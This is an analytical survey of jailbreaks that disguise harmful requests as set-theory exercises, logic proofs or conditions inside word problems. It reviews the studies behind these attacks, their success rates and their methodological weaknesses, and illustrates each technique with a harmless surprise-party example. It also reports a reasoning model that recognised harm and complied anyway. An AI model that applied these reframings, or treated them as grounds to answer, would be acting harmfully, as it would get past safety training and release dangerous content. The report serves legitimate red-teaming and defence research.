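# Jailbreaks that recast harmful requests as mathematical, logical or planning problems

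## Refusal training, reasoning models and how attacks are counted

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks use role play, and others use odd spellings or rare languages. The ones in this report present the request as a problem to solve, such as an exercise in set theory, a logic proof, a condition in a word problem, or a planning task spread over several turns. A model that refuses a request stated plainly will sometimes answer it while solving the problem.

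As a harmless example, suppose a family gives a chat assistant the plans for Dana's surprise party and tells it to keep the venue from her. Dana asks where the party is, and the assistant declines to say. She then gives it an exercise about sets that doesn't mention the party. One set contains the places in town with a private booking on Saturday evening, another contains the places that seat forty people, and according to the plans, exactly one place is in both. She asks which place it is. If the assistant treats this as an exercise, it finds the intersection and answers that the only member is the boathouse, which tells Dana the venue.

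In the real cases, the content is dangerous, and the model's refusal comes from training rather than a family's instruction. As before, both messages ask for the same information, and we need to explain why the refusal doesn't carry over from one to the other. Any explanation has to start with what the training taught the model.

### What refusal training teaches

Refusal training is fine-tuning on a particular kind of example. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model's weights until the refusal becomes the likely reply. On its own this would tend to produce a model that declines everything, so they mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity to be minimised as a weighted sum:

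loss = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

A larger α buys more resistance to attack, at some risk to ordinary usefulness.

The refusals used in training can be very uniform. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a training set with two harmless requests for every harmful one, where each harmful request gets one of twenty stock refusals picked at random. Most of the refusals in the safety dataset that *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled open by declining and then give a reason. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that a training mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

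A model that learns to refuse from so few examples may have learned something general about harm, or it may have learned how harmful requests tend to be worded. Xue and colleagues found a good deal of the latter. They removed the harmful part of harmful training requests and kept the rest of the wording. A request for help making a fake testimonial video, for instance, contains the innocent phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and training teaches the model to associate those phrases, as well as the fakery, with refusal. Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training with α at 0.2, it refused 71.4% of them, and 45.4% once the researchers had paraphrased them to resemble the originals less. When the harmless part of the training mix was general instruction data, the same model came to refuse almost 96% of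 the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics exercises. When the researchers used the cleaned-up requests for that part instead, the figure fell to about 1%.

Xue and colleagues were studying models that refuse too much, but their result suggests that the opposite problem is worth testing for. If refusal depends partly on wording, a model may no longer refuse a harmful request once it is reworded. Dana's exercise, for example, contains nothing that sounds like a question about a secret.

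One response is to train on disguised requests as well as plain ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of plain and adversarial requests with harmful and harmless examples of each, and found that training on even 2,000 of its items considerably strengthened a model's safeguards. Such data helps with the disguises it contains and perhaps with similar ones, but it does not guarantee protection against disguises that nobody had collected.

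OpenAI has gone at the problem from the other end. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training makes the model sort prompts into safe and unsafe by the intent they seem to express, and that the sorting breaks down when the prompt hides its intent. They gave OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, two prompts that asked for the same hazardous technical information. It answered the one that could have passed for a physics exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more like a request for instructions. For GPT-5 the company therefore moved to what it calls safe-completion training, which scores the answer:

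reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors, safety and helpfulness, run from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little. In a controlled comparison of two otherwise matched models, the new method improved safety on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. A reward based on the answer should, in principle, depend less on how the request was disguised. However, the test prompts came from ChatGPT traffic, so the comparison provides little evidence about requests deliberately rewritten as mathematics.

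### What reasoning training rewards

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train such a model through further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one version of this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Its first model, R1-Zero, learned from a very plain signal. For each question the system sampled sixteen attempts. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the submitted code against a set of tests, and gave a reward for being correct. A second reward, with equal weight, went to attempts that put their reasoning between the designated tags. The system then scored each attempt against its siblings:

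advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If all sixteen attempts follow the format, four are correct, and a correct answer is worth 1, the average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

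This scheme scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. That is appropriate for mathematics problems, but the training questions include none from which the model could learn that refusing is sometimes right.

The released model, R1, received some safety training. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used it to score R1's whole response, including the chain of thought. But DeepSeek used rewards of this sort only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. It kept the period short because longer training against a learned reward model can lead to reward hacking, where the model being trained learns to score well without behaving better.

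Other developers have put more emphasis on safety. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason over its written content policies before replying, so a reasoning model may well have seen many chains of thought that end in a refusal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found somewhat more unsafe answers from the reasoning branch of the open Olmo 3 models than from the ordinary branch, but could not isolate the cause. A later section covers how reasoning training affects safety overall.

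### Helper, target and judge

Most experiments on these jailbreaks assume black-box access, in which the attacker can send text to the model, read the reply and revise the text, as any customer can. A white-box attacker can also inspect the model's weights and internal signals, but recasting a request as a problem doesn't require that access.

These experiments use up to three models. The target model is the one being attacked. In some experiments, a helper model first rewrites the requests. The judge, which is a classifier or another language model, labels the target's response as harmful or not. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) used GPT-4.1-Mini as the helper and GPT-5-Nano as the judge, and tested eight targets ranging from the older Vicuna-13B to GPT-5.

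A judge needs to see the original request to tell whether a jailbreak succeeded. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines a jailbreak in three steps. The attacker transforms a harmful request into a new prompt, the target responds to that prompt, and the judge compares the response with the original request. If the judge saw only Dana's exercise and the reply "the boathouse", it would find a correct solution to an ordinary problem about sets, because it wouldn't know that Dana wanted the venue.

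### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the judge labels the target's response harmful:

attack success rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of requests, and each S is 1 if the judge labels the response to that request harmful and 0 otherwise. If a researcher reformulates 200 requests and the judge labels 90 of the responses harmful, the rate is 45%.

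That number alone doesn't measure the reformulation's effect, because safety-trained models answer some harmful requests when asked outright. So the researcher also sends the same 200 requests unmodified. If the judge labels 20 of those responses harmful, the baseline is 10%, and the reformulation has added 35 percentage points.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the unmodified requests. On requests from the HarmBench collection, Zhang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 46.3% when the helper rebuilt the request as a coherent mathematical problem, 11.0% when they only added mathematical symbols or layout and left the wording readable, and 10.0% when they left the request unmodified. Adding notation alone therefore seems to have made little difference, though the comparison is slightly rough because only four of the eight targets faced those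 versions, and the baseline for those four averages 8.0%. On Vicuna-13B, one reformulation, into quantum mechanics, scored 21.4%, slightly below the 22.0% for the plain requests.

Baselines also vary by subject. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models against eleven jailbreaks of many kinds and found that unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. The two categories had nearly equal rates under attack, although the jailbreaks had increased the rate only for violent crimes. Three of the eight models were safer under attack than without it, perhaps because they failed to follow the altered prompt or because they recognised a jailbreak and refused. The judge may also have misread some of the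 disguised answers. The 11% baseline is not a general property of the models, because the researchers chose their test requests from those that at least two of twelve screening models had answered unsafely.

Then there is the number of tries. Many studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts gets through, and with K independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over ninety attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how far this can go without any jailbreak at all. They sent fifty harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording, a hundred times each. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted success on all fifty, and a language model with a stricter rubric counted half. In the same study's main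 comparison, the plain requests had scored zero on that model with both judges. A fair baseline, then, gets as many attempts as the attack does. (The distance between the two judges is a separate difficulty, and a worse one when the response is a solved problem.)

### The usual test sets

Four public collections of harmful requests recur in these experiments. The oldest is AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It contains 520 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, with some repetition, since 24 of them ask how to make a bomb.

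Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to make attacks comparable across papers. It has 510 behaviours, 400 of them purely textual, and supplies its own trained classifier as a judge. Some studies use only part of it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 159 behaviours.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller. It pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so testers can detect a defence that refuses anything on a sensitive subject.

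*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces StrongREJECT, which consists of 313 forbidden prompts and a grader that scores each response from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. Any other response gets the average of two ratings, for how specific and how convincing it is, so a vague or incoherent reply scores low even though it isn't a refusal.

### Neighbouring attacks

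The jailbreaks described here turn the request into the problem, or into a part of the problem that the model must work out to finish. Two other attacks on reasoning models look similar but work differently. In the first, the attacker forges reasoning text, so that the model continues from a chain of thought it never produced. Dana might slip in a note, in the assistant's own style, concluding that it is fine to tell her. Xu and colleagues exclude a similar attack from their survey, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's response, because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour. In the second, the attacker puts a long harmless puzzle in front of an unchanged request. Dana could make the assistant work through a page of sudoku before asking where her party is, but the question would still be in plain words, so disguise would not explain a failure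 to refuse it.

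## Rewriting a request as mathematics or formal logic

Dana's exercise about the private booking and the forty seats is a reformulation. It replaces her original wording with a coherent formal problem that has the same structure and the same answer. Two other ways of putting a request into symbols are easy to mistake for reformulation.

She could have kept the words "where is my party?" and put quantifiers and summation signs among them, or written the words as the terms of a sum. Both are surface notation, and anyone who ignores the symbols can still read the question.

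She could also have used a cipher. If she replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, the question becomes "xifsf jt nz qbsuz?" Few people could read that at a glance, but the wording is all still there, and anyone who knows the rule can get it back exactly. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, make this part of their definition. If T is the rule and x is any text, there must be an inverse rule for which

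T⁻¹(T(x)) = x

Reformulation can't be reversed in this way, because different requests can lead to the same exercise. A caterer who needed to know where to deliver the food could set the same exercise as Dana.

A cipher can work as a jailbreak only if the model can read it. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini text in a substitution code it had never learned, it got no benchmark questions right and gave no harmful answers. They then put examples of the code in the prompts of two other models. Gemini 3 Flash learned to read it well, losing at most 7.3 percentage points on three ordinary benchmarks, but its rate of harmful answers to AdvBench requests rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 12%. So a model can understand a request in an unfamiliar form well enough to answer it and still fail to refuse it, even when every word of the request is present.

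Researchers define these categories differently, which affects what their averages mean. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran thirty published jailbreaks against ten models and found that "formal wrappers" had the highest average success rate, at 66.0%, while rephrasing in ordinary language had the lowest, at 39.3%. But their formal group covers code, specifications and templates, and the thirty jailbreaks include neither of the set-theory and logic attacks described below. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list set theory and formal logic separately from a Base64 cipher, but group all of them as text encodings because any of them can get past a classifier that checks only a request's surface form.

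### What sets, predicates and quantifiers keep

Written in logic, Dana's exercise might look like this. The variable x ranges over the places in town. A predicate is a property that a place either has or lacks, so let B(x) mean that x has a private booking on Saturday evening, and F(x) that x seats forty people. The quantifier ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The claim that exactly one place meets both conditions is then

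∃x (B(x) ∧ F(x) ∧ ∀y (B(y) ∧ F(y) → y = x))

In words, there is a place x with both properties, and any place y with both properties is that same x. This is equivalent to the set version, in which the intersection B ∩ F has exactly one member.

The formula keeps everything that determines the answer: the two conditions, the requirement that both hold, and the number of places that meet them. It omits the party, the surprise, and the fact that Dana is the one person who shouldn't find out. The formula is a statement that is either true or false, so Dana has to add an instruction, such as "find x", to turn it back into a request.

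The letters B and F are also a problem for her, because in logic they could stand for anything. If she leaves out the sentence explaining that B(x) means a private booking, the assistant can manipulate the formula without ever identifying the boathouse. A reformulation therefore has to keep some ordinary words to stay connected to its subject, but its writer can choose which. She could write "has a private booking", which reveals little, or "is the venue of Dana's surprise party", which reveals everything, without changing the logic around it.

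Published examples tend to leave the subject of the original request recognizable. Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of encodings came up earlier, argue that after a thorough reformulation nobody can recover the harmful intent without solving the problem. But the predicates in their printed examples come with plain-English explanations that name the actors and acts of the original request. The sentence that made the request is gone, but a reader can still tell what it was about without proving anything.

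### Making the answer concrete again

Suppose the assistant tells Dana that the intersection of the two sets has one member, since exactly one place belongs to both. This is correct and harmless to her family, because the assistant reveals the secret only if it names the place. Mathematicians often prove that something exists without identifying it, and a model that answers a reformulated request the same way reveals nothing secret.

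A solution expressed only in sets and variables is useless to someone who wants dangerous instructions. The harm appears when the model translates the solution back into real things and actions. The prompts in the experiments described here therefore combine the formal problem with some form of request for a concrete answer. Zhang and colleagues call this request critical.

The model has a second chance to refuse when it writes out the concrete answer, because its own text is then in ordinary language and resembles the content its developers trained it not to produce. In a successful jailbreak, the model continues anyway, so an explanation that covers only how it processes the prompt would be incomplete.

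The other is that a success rate reflects the whole prompt, including the request for a concrete answer. If researchers compare that prompt with a bare harmful request, they have changed at least two things at once. Asking for a worked illustration, for instance, might make models more likely to answer whatever the subject. One of the experiments below controls for this, and two don't.

### MathPrompt

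Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues (2024) drew attention to this kind of rewriting with MathPrompt, an attack they introduced in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics*. They took 120 questions about harmful behaviour, four fifths of them from public collections and the rest written by experts. GPT-4o, the helper model, turned each question into a problem that drew on set theory, abstract algebra and symbolic logic. The target models then answered each problem once, and HarmBench's classifier judged the responses.

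On average, the classifier labelled 73.6% of the responses harmful, compared with about 1% when the researchers sent the original questions. Rates for individual targets ranged from 65.8% to 87.5%.

Bethany and colleagues count thirteen targets, but only eleven are distinct models. Two Gemini models were each tested twice, once with Google's adjustable safety filters at their default setting and once with the filters off. Leaving out the duplicates barely changes the average success rate, which becomes 73.5%. The filters had little effect. Turning them off raised the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74.2% to 75.0%, a difference of one question out of 120, and on Gemini 1.5 Flash from 65.8% to 73.3%, a difference of nine questions.

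These results come from 2024 models, so the size of the effect is not a guide to current ones. It also varies between studies using the same kind of set-theory rewriting. The MathPrompt study reported a 77.5% attack success rate on GPT-4o mini. Zhang and colleagues later tested the same model and got 60.4% on HarmBench and 70.0% on JailbreakBench, using a different helper, a different judge and different requests. Maple and colleagues point out that such differences make success rates hard to compare across benchmarks. Comparing rewritten requests with plain ones within each study is more informative, and in 2024 that difference was very large.

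To explain it, Bethany and colleagues looked at how far the rewriting had moved each question from its original meaning. They used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of agreement between two vectors a and b is

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

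Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.27 between the vectors for the original questions and those for their mathematical versions. The two sets of prompts also formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map of the vectors. The researchers concluded that the rewriting fundamentally changes how the language model represents the request, and that this lets the harmful content past its safeguards.

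I don't think the measurement can support that.

The vectors came from a small embedding model separate from the eleven targets. A low score means that this model placed the two texts far apart, possibly because it handles set notation poorly. The targets evidently handled the notation well. About three-quarters of their answers were on the subject of the original question, so they must have recovered much of its meaning.

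There were also no control pairs, such as a harmless question and its mathematical version or two unrelated questions, so the score of 0.27 is hard to interpret. If a recipe and its set-theory equivalent also score about 0.27, the number reflects a change of style and has nothing to do with safety. The separate clusters have the same weakness, since plain questions on any subject would probably separate from mathematics problems.

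### Reformulation compared with surface notation

MathPrompt did not establish whether the mathematics itself or the thorough rewriting that came with it made the attack work. Zhang and colleagues presented a direct comparison at the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence in May 2026. They tested three reformulations, all written by a helper model. The first used set theory, as MathPrompt had. The second, which was new, turned the request into a theorem to prove in first-order logic. The third used the formalism of quantum mechanics.

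They compared these with three surface notations, which a simple program produced without a helper. One wrote pieces of the request as the terms of a sum, another wrote the same pieces as a conditional probability, and the third scattered mathematical symbols through the text.

The HarmBench averages given earlier (46.3% and 11.0%) don't cover the same models. Only GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B faced the surface notations, and the other four include GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, which resisted reformulation better than most. On the four models that faced everything, reformulation averaged 56.2%, surface notation 11.0% and plain requests 8.0%. The like-for-like gap is therefore about 45 percentage points, ten more than the published averages suggest. Here are the averages for those four models, worked out from the individual results:

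| Version of the request | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Set theory (reformulation) | 60.4% | 70.8% |
| Formal logic (reformulation) | 59.4% | 66.3% |
| Quantum mechanics (reformulation) | 48.9% | 55.5% |
| Terms of a sum (surface notation) | 15.4% | 11.3% |
| Scattered symbols (surface notation) | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Conditional probability (surface notation) | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Plain request | 8.0% | 5.8% |

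Every reformulation did far better than every surface notation on both sets of requests. Set theory and formal logic did almost equally well, so the weakness doesn't seem to depend on one branch of mathematics.

Surface notation has some effect, but the low averages obscure it because they combine increases on some models with decreases on others. Laying out the request as a sum raised GPT-4o mini's rate on HarmBench from 12.6% to 30.2%, and also raised the rates for Gemini and Llama. It cut Claude's rate from 10.7% to 1.3%. Perhaps the odd layout itself triggered Claude's refusals, though the experiment can't confirm that.

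The researchers suggest that the quantum mechanics reformulation worked less well because its labels used revealing words, which let the model recognise the intent. This is possible, but their formal-logic examples also contain revealing words, and formal logic worked well. They also suggest that some models couldn't follow the physics. That fits the results for Vicuna-13B, an older and weaker model, on which quantum mechanics did much worse than the other two reformulations.

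Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they can't attribute the 45-point gap to the depth of the rewriting alone, because the reformulated prompts also differed from the surface notations in length, complexity and formatting. In their conclusion, they nonetheless call depth the decisive factor.

The researchers also gave the target different instructions for the two families, a difference they describe in an appendix but don't list among the confounds. They asked for a solution and a concrete illustration of it with the reformulations, and asked the model to decode the message and respond in detail with the surface notations. An instruction to decode something might well make a model more likely to refuse. A cleaner comparison would give both families the same instruction and add a version in which the helper rewrites the request at the same length in ordinary prose.

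They did run one test related to length, in which they repeated the text of each prompt so that the target received it twice in a row. Earlier research had found that repetition improves models' performance on tasks that don't require reasoning, so it might have strengthened the attacks. But it made almost no difference. Over 56 comparisons, the average change was a drop of 0.46 percentage points, and 48 of the changes were five points or less.

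This makes it unlikely that longer prompts succeed just because of their length. It is weaker evidence about complexity, because a second copy of a problem adds no new ideas. The largest change, an unusual one, was for scattered symbols on Llama 3 8B, where repetition raised the success rate from 6.9% to 20.1% on HarmBench and from 7% to 16% on JailbreakBench. This may be a quirk of one small model, but it appeared on both sets of requests.

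### LogiBreak and the safety-training assumption

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Jailbreak*, began with a theory of why such attacks work and built one to fit it. Safety training, they argue, covers a fairly narrow range of word sequences. A request that keeps its meaning but falls outside that range may not trigger a refusal. They write the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem, in which x is the harmful request, F is a way of transforming it and M is the target model:

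maximise the probability that M(F(x)) is not a refusal, subject to Sim(x, F(x)) ≥ τ

Sim measures similarity of meaning, and τ is the minimum similarity needed for a rewrite to count as preserving the request. Without the constraint, the problem would be trivial, because a model will answer a question about something else.

They use translation into first-order logic as F and call the resulting attack LogiBreak. Their argument for it rests on a "working assumption" that logical expressions hardly overlap with the prompts used in safety training. They base this on a survey of earlier safety datasets, which consist of natural language. The assumption is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they couldn't inspect the data behind closed models such as GPT-3.5. Models are trained on plenty of logic outside safety training, which would explain how they can interpret a formula that their safety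 training never covered.

To check that the translation preserves meaning, the researchers turned the formulas back into natural language and compared the results with the original requests. They used BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using a language model's vectors. Scores ranged from about 0.90 to 0.95 in five languages.

That looks like the opposite of the MathPrompt finding, where a similarity of 0.27 was supposed to show that the meaning had shifted. In fact the two are compatible. Bethany and colleagues compared a plain question with a page of mathematics, and Peng and colleagues compared a plain request with another plain sentence, after removing the logic. Together they suggest that the rewritten text looks very different but that a capable reader can still get the content back. (The high scores also lack a control, as there is no figure for mismatched pairs.)

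The main English experiment tested LogiBreak on six models using JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. With one attempt per request, LogiBreak's average success rate was 70.0%, 63.7% or 41.8%, depending on which of three judges scored the responses. For plain requests, the same judges' figures were 9.7%, 0.5% and 1.3%, respectively. With five attempts, LogiBreak's rate under the strictest judge rose from 41.8% to 64.0%. The judges' scores differ enough to need separate discussion, but all three put LogiBreak far above plain requests.

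LogiBreak also includes a control that the two earlier comparisons lacked. Peng and colleagues replaced the formula with the plain request and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the part that asks for a concrete answer. Over five attempts, with a Llama model as judge, the average success rate across five targets fell from about 81% to about 2%, so the surrounding instructions alone can't explain the attack's success. When they kept the formula and removed only the prompt's opening phrase, the average was still about 70%.

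For comparison, the researchers also tested a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, on three of the models. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted every request as a success. The strictest judge put the success rate between 2% and 31%, because the models often failed to decode the message and replied with nonsense. With the same judge and models, LogiBreak scored between 48% and 75%. A formula is presumably unfamiliar to the safeguards but still easy for the model to read.

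LogiBreak's formulas are less of a disguise than Dana's exercise, however. They turn the words of the request into the names of predicates. Applied to her original question, this kind of translation would give something like

∃x ∃y (SurpriseParty(x) ∧ Venue(y) ∧ HeldAt(x, y))

The rewritten prompt loses the grammar of her question but keeps most of its vocabulary, so by the definition used here it lies somewhere between reformulation and surface notation. It is surprising that it works at all, because Zhang and colleagues achieved little by adding symbols to a readable request. The two experiments used different models and instructions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that breaking up the sentence matters more than hiding the words.

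### Keeping the logic and changing the words

If logical form gets a request past the safeguards, the names of the predicates shouldn't matter, because logic treats SurpriseParty(x) and Celebration(x) the same way. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested this in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, a study of six models and ten languages.

Researchers followed LogiBreak's method to turn 200 HarmBench requests and 520 AdvBench requests into English formulas. For the other languages, they translated only the predicate names and kept the logical form. The English formulas raised GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench from 4.0% to 61.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate stayed at 6.0%. Claude usually explained why the action described in the formula was dangerous, and sometimes explained how to read the formula instead of carrying it out. So a model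 can evidently recognise a harmful request in logical form, even if Claude's safety training included no logical expressions, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

The results in other languages are evidence that the form of a request doesn't fully explain the unsafe answers. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 80.0% of the English formulas, but to only 12.0% of the same formulas with Swahili names, which is lower than its 17.0% for plain requests in Swahili. Much of that drop is probably due to the model not understanding Swahili well, since it scored 35% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in Swahili, compared with 72% in English. Poor comprehension is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o, which scored 84% on that test in Spanish and 87% in English. Its unsafe rate was still 17 points lower with Spanish names than with English ones, at 44.0%.

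Atil and colleagues also examined whether formulas with certain logical operators were more effective than others. All the formulas contained "there is". In the HarmBench set, 15% contained a negation and 20% a conditional (an "if … then" statement). In the AdvBench set, 8% contained a negation and 37% a conditional.

On HarmBench, formulas with a negation succeeded more often, and formulas with a conditional succeeded less often except on Claude. On AdvBench, formulas with a negation succeeded less often, and the conditional had no clear effect. The researchers compared formulas as they occurred, and didn't add or remove operators while keeping the request the same. The conflicting results are weak evidence about the effect of negation, because requests that need a "not" may differ from the others in what they ask for, and only about thirty formulas in one set and forty in the other contained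 a negation.

The experiment with predicate names was better controlled because the researchers replaced the names with synonyms but kept the request and the logical form the same. On HarmBench in English, the unsafe rate changed by 31.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 15.5 for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, 12.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.5 for Qwen2.5-14B and 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's change was small partly because its unsafe rate was already so low.

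The choice of words makes a considerable difference for most of the models, but it is harder to say which kinds of words help. The published figures give the size of each change but not its direction, and the researchers didn't sort the synonyms by how alarming they sound. Milder names might have hidden the intent, or more precise names might have made the request easier to follow. The researchers also didn't report how much the rates would vary if they ran the same formulas twice, though that variation should be small because the models were set to give their most likely answer each time.

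Turning the request into a formula had a larger effect than changing the words inside it, even if every change in the rate of unsafe answers was a fall from the main experiment. In that case, the rate would be 45.5% for GPT-4o, 49.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and at least 50% for the other three vulnerable models. None of these five gave unsafe answers to more than 13.5% of the plain requests.

But turning a request into a formula changes several things at once. It removes the original sentence, including its tone and its appearance of asking for something, and substitutes a technical exercise. None of these experiments separates the effects of those changes from the effect of the logic. One test would be to give models the same predicate names as an unordered list, with the same request for a concrete answer. If the success rate stayed high, the quantifiers and connectives would have contributed little,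 and the loss of the original sentence would be the better explanation.

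## Making the request a condition of a reasoning question

Dana could also leave her question in plain words and put it inside another one. For example, she could give the assistant a word problem that asks when she will arrive if she leaves home at six o'clock and walks at 5 km/h to the venue of her surprise party. According to the family's plans, the boathouse is 3 km from her home, so she would arrive at 6:36. The assistant has to look up the venue to work this out, and if it shows its working, it will probably reveal the venue by writing that the boathouse is 3 km away.

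The walking problem is an example of embedding, which places a request inside an ordinary reasoning question as a condition needed to solve it. Reformulation turned Dana's whole request into an exercise about sets and removed the party from the text. The walking problem can still contain the words "surprise party", though most of its text is about something else. A filter that searches for mentions of the party would block the walking problem but not the set exercise.

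Embedding also differs from putting a page of sudoku before the question. The assistant could finish the sudoku and then decline to name the venue, because neither task depends on the other. It can't solve the walking problem without dealing with the venue.

The assistant could avoid the leak by calling the distance d and answering that Dana arrives d/5 hours after six. That answer is correct and gives nothing away, much like a proof that exactly one place is in both sets. But a model that has learned to finish with a number will tend to work out the number. The leak is also mostly in the working, because from "6:36" alone Dana could learn only how far away the party is.

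### HauntAttack

In the main experiment on embedding, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025, *HauntAttack*) took six kinds of reasoning questions, including grade-school problems from GSM8K and harder ones from the MATH collection, and replaced one condition in each question with a harmful request from AdvBench. Across eleven reasoning models, the attack succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the best existing jailbreak they tested.

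The 11-point margin is a gain over another attack, so it doesn't measure how much embedding adds to a plain request. Some reasoning models answer many plain requests anyway. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the distilled versions of R1, smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. On StrongREJECT's prompts in their original wording, the smallest model averaged 0.62 out of 1 and the 32-billion-parameter model 0.25. These scores measure the quality of answers, so they can't be subtracted from a success rate, but they suggest that part of the 70% reflects weak safeguards in some of the models.

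Even so, the result suggests that a request does not have to be unreadable to get through. Surface notation also left the wording readable, but it succeeded only about 11% of the time in the comparison of encodings described earlier. The models, judges and requests were all different, so the two results are only loosely comparable. Still, it may matter a great deal whether the request is what the user asks for or something the model must resolve to reach an answer.

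Ma and colleagues describe a case in which a model identified the harm in a request and complied anyway. R1 can do this even when the request isn't embedded in a reasoning question. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues print its response to a plain request for help hiding a large event from the police. R1's chain of thought covers whether the event might be illegal and whether to recommend a lawyer, but its answer then starts listing ways to keep the event quiet.

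*EquaCode* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) introduced an attack of the same name that combines equations with code by making the model complete a program to solve for an unknown. The attack succeeded on an average of 91.19% of AdvBench requests across five GPT models and 97.62% across five other recent models, but on only 17.88% with Llama 3.1 405B.

### Four models and a correlation

Ma and colleagues argue that stronger reasoners are more vulnerable to embedding. Their evidence is a comparison of R1 with three of its distilled versions, using scores on the 2024 AIME competition as the measure of reasoning ability:

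| Model | Parameters | Base model | AIME 2024 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 75% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56% | 78% |
| R1 | 671 billion | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 80% | 85% |

The four models rank in the same order in both of the last two columns, and the correlation between the columns is about 0.94. Four points are too few for this to be decisive, because two unrelated measures would still rank four models in the same order one time in twenty-four.

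A bigger difficulty is that almost everything else about the models changes along with the AIME score. R1 has about 450 times as many parameters as the smallest model. The four models come from four different bases, two of them already specialised in mathematics. R1 learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, whereas the distilled models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek did not run reinforcement learning on these smaller models directly. The Qwen versions trained on about 800,000 samples that R1 had helped to produce.

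Their safety training differed too. R1 had a short period of reinforcement learning with a safety reward, and the distilled models had none of their own. According to the list of base models in *DeepSeek-R1*, the three in the table started from versions that had not yet had the usual training as assistants, so any tendency to refuse presumably came mostly from R1's examples. This difference in safety training can't explain the correlation, because a safety reward should have made R1 less vulnerable, and R1 was the most vulnerable of the four. It does make the comparison harder to interpret, because nobody knows how high R1's rate would have been without the reward.

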